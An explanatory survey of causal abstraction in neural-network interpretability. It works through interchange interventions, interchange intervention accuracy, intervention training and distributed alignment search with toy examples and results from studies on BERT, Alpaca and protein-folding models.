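# Testing supplied causal models of neural networks and discovering high-level variables from their internals

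## Networks, causal models and high-level variables

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers usually hope to find a short algorithm over quantities that mean something to a person. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network. So far people have mostly used the theory for testing. As Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar observe in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), an expert typically proposes the algorithm and then checks whether the network implements it. Their paper belongs to a newer and smaller body of work on learning the algorithm's variables from the network itself. Testing and discovery share one set of concepts, and a single toy task can illustrate nearly all of them.

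### The network as a known causal model

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights and passes each result through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the output list is a neuron, or unit. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

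Anyone who has a network's weights can read every activation and overwrite any of them during a run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The Stanford AI Lab finds this something of a paradox, because tracing all the arithmetic does not show whether the model is robust to certain inputs or safe to deploy. Nobody has comparable access to the weather, an economy or a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask readers to imagine a neuroscientist who could record all neural activity and change any of it at will. People who study artificial networks are in that position, limited only by how much computation they can run. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that such a neuroscientist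 would still be far from understanding thought.

This access is what allows researchers to treat a network as a causal model. A causal model M has three ingredients:

- a set of variables;
- for each variable X, a set of values that X can take;
- for each variable X, a mechanism, which is a function that computes X from certain other variables, the parents of X.

Variables without parents are the inputs. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the remaining variables in order. In a neural network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the mechanisms are the layer formulas. An algorithm written by a person also fits the definition of a causal model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies addition in a Llama language model, follows the now usual practice of writing both the network and the hypothesis about it as causal models so they can be compared.

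An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and discards the mechanism that would normally compute it. The altered model then computes everything downstream of that variable, while everything upstream stays the same. M(x; X ← v) denotes the result of running M on input x with X fixed at v. Intervening on a network takes a few lines of code.

### A task with an obvious algorithm

In the hierarchical equality task the input is four objects, x₁ to x₄. The correct output is true when "x₁ equals x₂" has the same truth value as "x₃ equals x₄". So (a,a,b,b) is true because both pairs match, (a,b,c,d) is true because neither does, and (a,a,b,c) is false. Psychologists have long used tasks of this kind to study reasoning about relations. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables and one output:

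L = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

R = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

O = 1 if L = R, otherwise 0

We call this causal model A. It is a high-level model, and L and R are high-level variables because a person can say what they stand for, but they don't appear in the network's code.

Now for a network that solves the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard built one by hand, with thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. They use it on inputs of 0 and 1, but it works equally well on the whole numbers from 1 to 6, which are handier here. The first layer computes

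h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, and their sum p is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. In the same way q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference between x₃ and x₄. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output unit combines these four into

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

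An output of y = 0 counts as true and anything above zero as false. If both differences are zero, y is zero. If just one of them is non-zero, y is a hundredth of that difference, so the answer is false. If both are non-zero, the subtracted term wins and y is zero again. (It would lose if one difference were more than 199 times the other, which cannot happen with numbers from 1 to 6.)

Published experiments mostly use trained networks and richer inputs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), for instance, each object is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and two objects are equal only if they agree in all four coordinates. A trained network's weights rarely have the tidy pattern of the hand-built network's, but the same concepts apply.

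### Alignment and constructive abstraction

The network and the algorithm give the same answers. To test whether they also work the same way, we first need an alignment, a proposal about which parts of the network correspond to L and R. The alignment assigns each high-level variable a block of low-level variables and a map that translates the block's activations into a value of the high-level variable. Blocks do not overlap, and some low-level variables may not belong to any block.

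Geiger, Harding and Icard align L with the block {h₁, h₂} of the small network and R with {h₃, h₄}. The map for L returns 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On any real input, they are equal only when both are zero. The output O corresponds to y. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any alignment discards detail in only three ways. It drops variables (here the second layer), merges several variables into one (h₁ and h₂ into L), and merges many values into one (every non-zero difference becomes L = 0).

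What remains is a claim about interventions. Let τ be the map that translates a full set of activations, block by block, into values of the high-level variables, and let ω translate an intervention on whole blocks into the matching intervention on the high-level model. Then A is a constructive abstraction of the network N under this alignment if

τ( N(x; i) ) = A( τ(x); ω(i) )

for every input x and every intervention i that ω can translate. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The word "constructive" refers to the blocks. Weaker notions of abstraction ask only that the effects of interventions agree after translation; a constructive abstraction, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, put the distinction, also requires the translation to split over disjoint groups of low-level variables.

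The phrase "that ω can translate" matters because an intervention can produce activations that no input does. For example, no input sets h₁ and h₂ both to 3, since x₁ cannot be both greater and smaller than x₂. If someone set them both to 3, the map would return L = 1 because the two units are equal, but the later layers would respond as they do to a difference of 6. If such states counted, the algorithm would fail as a description of a network that someone built to implement it. The usual remedy is to leave the map undefined for activations that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the resulting relation interchange abstraction, which is constructive abstraction restricted to states that arise from actual inputs.

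### Swapping a value between two runs

The restriction motivates an experiment called an interchange intervention, which many researchers know as activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations in the block of interest, then runs it on the base, overwrites that block with the recorded values, and lets the run finish. The same operation on the algorithm sets L to the value it has on the source and recomputes O.

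For example, the base input (a,a,b,c) gives L = 1, R = 0 and an output of 0, while the source input (d,e,f,f) gives L = 0, R = 1 and also an output of 0. Putting the source's value of L into the base run gives L = 0 and R = 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. This prediction is demanding because neither run outputs 1 without the intervention. If the intervention only carried over the source's final answer, the network would still output 0.

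For the network's output to agree with the prediction, the chosen block must record only whether the first pair matches, and later layers must combine that with what they receive about the second pair of the base. In this example, the numbers 1 to 6 stand for the letters a to f. The first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base (1,1,2,3) and (0, 1, 0, 0) on the source (4,5,6,6). Copying the first two entries from source to base gives (0, 1, 0, 1), a state with p = 1 and q = 1. The output unit then computes ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which counts as true and agrees with the prediction.

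One agreement is one data point. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of agreements over a set D of base–source pairs. With B for the block aligned with L, and b and s for base and source,

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which N(b; B ← B(s)) and A(b; L ← L(s)) have the same output) ÷ (number of pairs in D).

The table gives five pairs. Its last two columns show the network's output under the correct alignment and under one that assigns L to the single unit h₁.

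| Base | Source | Predicted output | Output, h₁ and h₂ swapped | Output, only h₁ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,3) | (4,5,6,6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,2,3) | (5,4,6,6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,2,2) | (3,3,4,5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,5,3,3) | (1,1,4,6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6,2,1,4) | (3,3,5,5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-unit block scores 5 out of 5, an IIA of 100%, while the single unit scores 3 out of 5, or 60%. The single unit fails in some cases because h₁ responds only when x₁ is the larger of the two inputs, so swapping h₁ alone misses any difference in the other direction. The two columns use the same network and algorithm and differ only in the alignment.

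IIA can also be below 100% when the network's behaviour is perfect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" without error. One hidden unit is 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the other is 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network outputs true when their sum exceeds 1. The obvious high-level model has one variable for each input. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the first unit takes its value from the source input (true, false). The high-level model predicts true, but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs false. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 cases, and the network disagrees with the high-level model in six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. One small training update aimed at these swaps raised IIA to 100% without changing the network's behaviour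 on ordinary inputs.

Larger tasks have too many pairs to check them all, so researchers sample. Even if each of the four objects in the equality task is one of only three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs for each variable. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

### Four questions in one

"What does the network compute?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may want any of four things.

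Researchers may want to know which high-level variables a network contains. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on hierarchical equality and considered three high-level models of it. The first has two intermediate variables, L and R, which record whether the objects in the left and right pairs are equal. The second has only L and computes the rest in the final step. The third has a single intermediate variable that stores the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so input–output testing cannot distinguish them.

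They may instead want to know how the variables depend on one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a model that contains L but computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, so L has no influence on the output. This model shares some variables with A and gives identical answers, but its variables are connected differently. For the first pair in the table, it predicts that swapping L will leave the output at 0, unlike A.

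Where the network encodes each variable is a separate question, and the columns of the table differ only in this respect. In the small network the location is a pair of neurons, but a large network may spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes. An alignment then has to re-express the activations in new coordinates before dividing them into blocks. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such coordinates by gradient descent. Chang and colleagues treat finding the location as a problem in its own right, which arises once someone has supplied the causal model.

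Finally, we can ask whether these variables, with these dependencies and locations, respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. IIA provides only limited evidence about this. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses that the measure uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and graph. Chang and colleagues add that a high score supports a proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction. The variables, their dependencies and their proposed locations must also be specified before anyone can compute a score.

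## What an interchange-intervention test needs and what it returns

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) set out the order in which researchers usually make these choices. They formulate a high-level model, search for an alignment, and then run interchange interventions to test the model and alignment together. Every stage requires human input, but only the interventions produce evidence.

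### Hypothesis, alignment, intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. A high-level model of that method has an intermediate variable S = x + y, another variable W = z that carries the third number forward, and an output S + W. The researcher supplies this entire model before running the test. Geiger and colleagues suggest adapting such models from linguistics and cognitive science, which already have explicit theories of many tasks.

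The next step is to find S and W inside the network. The inputs and the output have obvious counterparts there, but S could be in any layer. A computer can search many locations, but the researcher decides which ones it may try and whether a location is a neuron, a whole vector or a subspace. Each alignment this produces is a further hypothesis. Ranking the alignments requires interventions, so in practice the search and the test run as one loop, in which the computer tries locations, scores each one and keeps the best.

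The researcher also picks the base–source pairs. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), the model predicts that swapping S will change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair, and the same holds for W, the model is a constructive abstraction of the network. A single pair shows much less, because a network that adds y and z first would also output 1 + 11 = 12 if the swapped location held that sum. With source (4,5,9), the two orders of addition give different outputs, 12 and 15. The test returns one IIA per location.

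Training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, would take less work, but Geiger and colleagues use another tiny adding network to show why a probe is not enough. The network's three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies only the second. A probe reads x + y perfectly from the first unit, but the network doesn't use that unit to produce its output. If we overwrite the unit with its value from the source input, the output stays at 6, while the high-level model predicts 12.

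### An experiment on language inference

Geiger and colleagues applied the procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Their dataset, MQNLI, builds sentence pairs from a template with slots for quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, negation, an adverb and a verb. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. A program labels the pairs using natural logic, which starts with how matching words relate, uses that to work out how the phrases containing them relate, and continues up a tree to the whole sentences.

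Geiger and colleagues derived the candidate models from the same tree. For each of its 14 intermediate nodes, they wrote a simplified model whose only intermediate variable is the logical relation between the two matching phrases at that node. For example, the pair "every silly professor sells not every book" and "every silly professor sells not every chair" is labeled neutral. If the relation between the two object noun phrases is replaced with the relation from a pair whose object noun phrases are identical, the model should predict entailment, since the two sentences now match everywhere.

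The experiments used two networks. BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test set after further training on MQNLI. A BiLSTM, an older recurrent design trained from scratch, reached 46.3%. Training also included pairs of matching phrases, labelled with the relations that the natural-logic model computes. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. BERT was therefore trained on the same relations that appear in the candidate models, which makes this a favourable case for supplied hypotheses.

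BERT computes a vector for every word at each of 12 layers, and trying every location for every variable would have taken too long. The search covered only 11 layers and, within them, only the vectors for words in the relevant phrases and for the special markers at the start of the input and at the sentence boundaries. With 14 variables, this required 154 sets of interventions, each taking a little over an hour.

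At each location they used 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs. For the main result, instead of reporting plain IIA, they looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between every two examples, in both directions, gave the predicted output. They also required that at least one swap in the set should change the output, because otherwise a set could qualify without the variable ever making a difference. On such a set the high-level model is an abstraction of the network without exception. The table gives the set's size as a percentage of the 1,000 examples, at the best location for each variable.

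| Relation between the two… | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| negations | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| subject quantifiers | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| subject nouns (lowest for BERT) | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The best result came from BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the object adjective in the first sentence. Probes, by contrast, detected the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location tested.

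Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 neighbours of the winning model, which add one word to the four in the object noun phrases or leave out one or two of them. All of them did worse, with scores between 8.8% and 37.2%. The evidence against some of these neighbours is strong, but the best-scoring one, which adds the subject noun of the first sentence, fell short of the winning model by only 11 examples in 1,000. The researchers selected the winning model's 383 examples after running the interventions on all 1,000. Those examples show where the model fits BERT, but not what BERT does with the other 617.

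### What a score supports

A later experiment put rival algorithms side by side. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave the language model Alpaca a price and asked it to answer yes only if the price lay between two bounds. They wrote four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound;
- two variables record whether it is above the lower bound and below the upper one;
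- one variable holds the midpoint of the two bounds, and the final step compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the interval;
- one variable holds the whole interval.

The best IIA was 0.90 and 0.86 for the two boundary models, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint model and 0.72 for the interval model. Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85. Random subspaces score about 0.50 for the boundary models and 0.60 for the other two, so the midpoint model's 0.70 is only about 0.10 above its random baseline.

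Both boundary models passed. They are compatible, because the one-variable model leaves the check on the upper bound to the final step. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that even the right kind of intervention narrows the answer only to a class of equivalent models, and only given the data and the modelling choices. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a matching output as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

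The score also depends on which inputs are tested. Geiger and colleagues therefore define IIA relative to both an alignment and a probability distribution over interventions. In the hand-built equality network, swapping the single unit h₁ scored 60%. If we only tested inputs where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, swapping h₁ alone would score 100%, because h₂ would always be zero.

Low scores are harder to interpret. The high-level model may be wrong, or it may be right and the researcher may have tested the wrong location, or the right location with the wrong encoding. Suppose a network computes L and R for the equality task but stores them in two units as u = L + R and v = L − R. The base input has L = 1 and R = 0, and the source input has L = 0 and R = 1. Replacing only L with its source value should make both variables 0, so the predicted output is 1. Swapping u changes nothing, because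 it is 1 in both runs. Swapping v, or both units, replaces R as well as L. The output is therefore 0 in all three cases, even though the network computes L and uses it.

A correct hypothesis can also fail for other reasons. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) notes that swaps at a single site miss redundant parts, because replacing one component may change nothing if others can produce the same effect on their own. The network's own mistakes can also lower IIA when the high-level model describes perfect performance, as in the Alpaca study. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) concludes that a failed test shows only that one intervention, at one site and strength and with one way of reading the result, gave no evidence of an effect.

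A researcher can therefore support a high-level model by finding one alignment under which it does well, but rejecting it outright would require showing that it does badly under every alignment, and no search covers them all. The midpoint model's failure counts against it more than it would on its own, because the same search found good alignments for the boundary models.

Most scores on real networks fall in between. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) find these intermediate scores especially hard to interpret, and say that the usual workflow can show that a hypothesis is imperfect without showing how to improve it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to compute "(p and q) or r" and tested whether an early location encoded the final answer. The IIA was about 0.78, but the location mainly tracked r, which equals the final answer whenever "p and q" is false.

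Such a score can arise if the location holds only r. Suppose p, q and r are each true half the time. The swap gives the predicted output whenever r is true in the source. When r is false in the source, it does so only if "p and q" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens in 10 cases out of 16. Overall, the swap gives the predicted output 81% of the time. A researcher who saw only the 0.78 could not tell whether the location held r or a noisy copy of the final answer. Li and colleagues found the missing variable only after sorting the inputs by how they behaved under swaps.

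### The variables that come out are the ones that went in

The procedure takes a network, a high-level model, a set of alignments to try and a set of input pairs, and returns a score for each alignment. Trying more alignments may raise the best score, and using different pairs may lower it, but the procedure only tests variables already in the high-level model. If BERT had relied on a count of the words that two sentences share, the results would not have included that count, only low scores for the relations the researchers had listed.

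IIA uses only the algorithm's predicted output, so the test may not need a complete algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tests a method that requires less. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states which of them a swap should yield, and the method reads the expected answers from the network itself. For a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, the list is those four labels in order, and the rule is that the network should choose the label in the position that was correct for the source. On benchmark tasks, this method did about as well as methods that require the full algorithm.

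The test still requires a variable, so someone had to decide that the position of the correct option was worth looking for. In another task, the variable is the carry in an addition such as 47 + 28, and the two listed answers are 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry. The researcher must already know what a carry does to list those answers.

### Is this a limitation?

For many tasks, the need to supply a causal model hardly matters. People who study language, arithmetic or reasoning often have good hypotheses, sometimes several competing ones, but they lack a way to find out whether a network works like any of them. Interchange interventions let them test this, and the hypotheses can fail. Two of the four models of Alpaca did badly, and no natural-logic variable fitted the BiLSTM on more than 2.5% of the examples. Because failure is possible, a good result is a reason to trust a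 hypothesis. If a method always returned some description of the network, we would need a different reason to trust that description.

The objection concerns tasks for which nobody has a hypothesis. Saulus and colleagues point out that we can propose a logic for two-digit addition because we know how to add. Even then, testing one candidate after another takes a lot of work. They argue that we cannot list the candidates at all for a system we do not fully understand, such as a network trained to solve protein folding.

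Protein folding is a good example, but work on folding networks complicates it. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (*Two Stages of Folding*, 2026) studied three networks that predict a protein's shape: ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They took a network's internal states for a hairpin, a strand that doubles back on itself, and inserted them while the network processed a protein with a helix in that place, or did the reverse. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 such experiments, the predicted structure took on the shape whose states were inserted.

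Lu and colleagues then drew hypotheses from biochemistry about what those states carry. Opposite charges attract and can hold the two sides of a hairpin together. When the team shifted the internal states of two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, all three networks began to predict hairpins. In ESMFold, giving both sides of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart.

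So researchers can test hypotheses about a folding network, but in these experiments they tested only single quantities that biochemists already knew to be important, such as charge, distance and a tendency to avoid water. They had no algorithm from sequence to structure whose intermediate variables they could check one by one. The claim by Saulus and colleagues is therefore right for complete high-level models but too strong for individual variables. If a folding network relies on a quantity that biochemists have not named, such experiments give no direct way to find it.

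### Training a network to fit the model

Researchers can also turn the procedure round, so that the high-level model stays fixed and the network changes to fit it. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, describes the same swap as both a means of analysis and a training signal. The small update that repaired the "x₁ and x₂" network was an example of interchange intervention training (IIT). For a high-level model A with variable V, and a network N with weights θ and a block B chosen to hold V, IIT minimises

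Σ Loss( A(b; V ← V(s)), N_θ(b; B ← B(s)) )

over pairs of a base b and a source s, where Loss measures how far apart the two outputs are. The corrections flow back through the base run and, from the swapped block, through the source run as well. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this sum is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse fails, since a network can give all the right answers with a loss above zero.

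In one of their experiments, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test set puts certain digits in positions where they never appear during training. An image network with standard training got 99.1% right on the training set and 0% on the test set. With IIT, it got 93.9% right on the test set, and its IIA there rose from 20.6% to 94.9%.

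The researchers supplied a lot of information to get this result. They chose the four digits as variables and assigned each one to the quarter of an early layer directly above it. They also specified that all four variables hold the same kind of value, which let the training procedure swap a digit from one position into another. Without this last specification, test accuracy was 0.09%.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the structure in both testing and IIT, and then either tests it or imposes it. IIT is the limiting case because the researcher fixes the variables, their dependencies and their locations, leaving only the weights to learn. A high IIA after IIT shows that the training worked, but it is not evidence that a network with ordinary training would use the same variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable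 Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which imposes a causal graph on networks that forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, warns that the results can also depend on how the graph is mapped to the network.

Geiger and colleagues also returned to MQNLI to teach BERT a natural-logic variable. With the variable in the sixth layer or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. For comparison, they trained BERT on extra sentence pairs, which they made by exchanging phrases between examples and labelled with the same high-level model. That network also solved the task perfectly, but its IIA was very low, so BERT can evidently solve the task without storing the variable where the researchers wanted it.

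## Learning where a variable is encoded

A correct high-level model can score badly if the researcher swaps the wrong part of the network. For example, the network with units u = L + R and v = L − R encodes both L and R, but swapping u, v or both never replaces L while leaving R alone. Earlier searches for alignments tried groups of neurons one after another, so they would have missed L in this network. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the coordinates in which a swap works.

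### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Picture the two units as a point in a plane, with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical one. Raising L by 1 moves the point one step right and one step up. Raising R by 1 moves it one step right and one step down. Each variable has its own diagonal, and the diagonals are at right angles. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

y₁ = (u + v)/√2 = √2 · L

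y₂ = (v − u)/√2 = −√2 · R

In the earlier example, the base input has L = 1 and R = 0, so (u, v) is (1, 1) and (y₁, y₂) is (1.41, 0). The source input has L = 0 and R = 1, so (u, v) is (1, −1) and (y₁, y₂) is (0, −1.41). Copying y₁ from source to base gives (0, 0), which is u = 0 and v = 0 in the original axes. The network has these values when L = 0 and R = 0, so it outputs 1, as the high-level model predicts. The same swap works for every pair of inputs because y₁ depends only on L and y₂ only on R.

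Nobody knows the right angle in advance for a real network. Suppose we swap along an axis at angle θ to the u axis. In this example, the patched state is u = 1 − sin 2θ and v = cos 2θ. At 0° the swap leaves the base state unchanged, and at 90° it produces the source state. At 30° the patched state is (0.13, 0.50), already close to the correct (0, 0) at 45°. Small changes in θ produce small changes in the patched state, so gradient descent can adjust θ toward the right angle.

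A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, so DAS replaces the angle with an orthogonal matrix Q, which can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations h(b) and h(s) at a chosen layer and position.
2. Multiply both by Q to get their rotated coordinates.
3. Overwrite k of the base's rotated coordinates with those of the source.
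4. Multiply the result by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation, and let the base run finish from there.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
6. Adjust Q to bring the network's output closer to the prediction.

Steps 2 to 4 replace the activations h(b) with

ĥ = Qᵀ( m ∘ Qh(s) + (1 − m) ∘ Qh(b) )

where m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. For a high-level variable V, training looks for the Q that minimises

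Σ CE( N(b; h ← ĥ), A(b; V ← V(s)) )

over pairs of base and source. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the predicted output a high probability. IIA itself would not work as a training signal, because it only counts agreements and does not change when an output moves slightly closer to the prediction.

This is essentially the loss from interchange intervention training, but here it changes only Q instead of the network's weights. The weights and the high-level model stay frozen. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own group of rotated coordinates, so swapping one group leaves the others unchanged. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the position and k.

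### Equality and word relations

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks, each with three high-level models that solve it perfectly. For hierarchical equality, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units. The other task, MoNLI, is natural language inference on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "taxi" replaced by "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. For MoNLI, they used BERT, which solved the task perfectly after fine-tuning, and looked only at the vector for the special token from which BERT makes its final classification.

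The table gives the best IIA for each high-level model, over the layers and subspace sizes they tried.

| Task | Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | equality of the left pair and of the right pair | 1.00 |
| Equality | equality of the left pair only | 0.99 |
| Equality | identity of the first object | 0.55 |
| MoNLI | negation, and whether one word entails the other | 1.00 |
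| MoNLI | whether one word entails the other | 1.00 |
| MoNLI | identity of one of the two words | 0.96 |

On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer for the causal model with both equalities, but stayed near chance everywhere for the model that stores the first object. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 for the two equalities, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of single neurons gave 0.73. In the second layer, the IIA of DAS for the two equalities fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

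Chang and colleagues later repeated the equality experiment with new networks and got an average IIA of 0.997 from DAS. They also reached 0.993 without rotation. To do this, they changed a weighted combination of individual neurons, which could lie in different layers, and made the changes larger than a plain swap would. The neuron search in the original study may therefore have scored low because it could try so few combinations of neurons, rather than because equality needs rotated coordinates.

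The MoNLI results separate the three high-level models much less clearly, since even the worst scored 0.96. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked inside the subspaces that DAS had found. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace to isolate the identity of a single input. This failed on the equality task, with an IIA of about 0.50, so the network seems to store the result of the comparison and not the objects compared. It succeeded on MoNLI, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace that appeared to hold "taxi entails car" in fact held "taxi" and "car" separately.

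IIA for word entailment could therefore be perfect even if the network had not yet computed the entailment at that point. A swap that replaces both words also replaces the relation between them, so the output changes as predicted. The second rotation revealed this only because the researchers had considered word identity as an alternative and could specify what swapping it should do.

### Learning the size of the subspace

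DAS requires the researcher to choose the size k in advance. A layer with 1,024 units allows 1,024 different sizes, and a researcher who tries only a few may miss the right one. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training. It gives each variable a stretch of consecutive rotated coordinates and learns where the stretch begins and ends.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a boundary that jumps from one whole number to the next, so Boundless DAS starts with a blurred one. The entries of m take values between 0 and 1. For coordinate i,

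mᵢ = σ((i − start)/β) · σ((end − i)/β)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β controls the blur. Take a stretch from 10 to 20. With β = 1, coordinate 19 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 21 a weight of 0.27, so the swap copies part of each. With β = 0.1 the weights are above 0.9999 and below 0.0001. Training lowers β gradually while it adjusts the boundaries and Q together. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1.

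The method comes from the Alpaca study. There, the two algorithms that check the price against one or both bounds passed, and the midpoint and interval algorithms failed. Wu and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each token position, from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, at seven of the 32 layers. The results of the checks appeared around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and again later at the last token before the answer. At the earlier site, the algorithm that checks both bounds scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the layer's dimensions.

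The learned location also worked for prompts outside the training set. An alignment for the lower-bound model, trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, had an IIA of 0.94 in that bracket and 0.95 in the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. For the model with both bounds, adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. IIA reached 0.71 even on prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, which suggests that Alpaca often makes the same checks on these prompts but goes wrong later. These results make it unlikely that the alignments merely fitted the training prompts.

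Other searches for a supplied variable have been much less successful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model with different post-training. The search covered four layers and two positions, and used 1,024 pairs of problems for training. On 64 new pairs, swapping the learned subspace gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. The subspaces were also large, at about half of the 4,096 dimensions.

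The carry is generally hard for DAS to locate. In the *MIB* benchmark, DAS was the best method overall for locating variables (sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons), but its best IIA for the carry in two-digit addition was 35% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. On multiple-choice science questions, it reached 84–88% for the position of the correct option. These models may not add by carrying, or they may encode the carry non-linearly, so that no rotation can isolate it. Geiger and colleagues had already noted that the swap would work with any invertible transformation, including non-linear ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the only team to enter the competition's causal-variable track extended DAS in this direction.

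### Learning the token position

In a language model, each layer has one vector for every token of the prompt, so the search also has to cover positions. Facts about a city or a person are not always stored at the last token of the name, though researchers often assume they are. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the position. This network takes as input a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the studied model's activations on the base and the source.

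Suppose the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". HyperDAS works in four steps:

1. A transformer encodes the description while attending to the activations from both runs.
2. An attention mechanism scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token alone. Here the best pairing is "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. The encoding of the description determines the subspace. HyperDAS learns one set of orthogonal directions for all concepts, then reflects it differently for each description.
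4. The base run continues with that subspace at "nna" replaced by its value at "Paris". If the swap works, the model answers "France".

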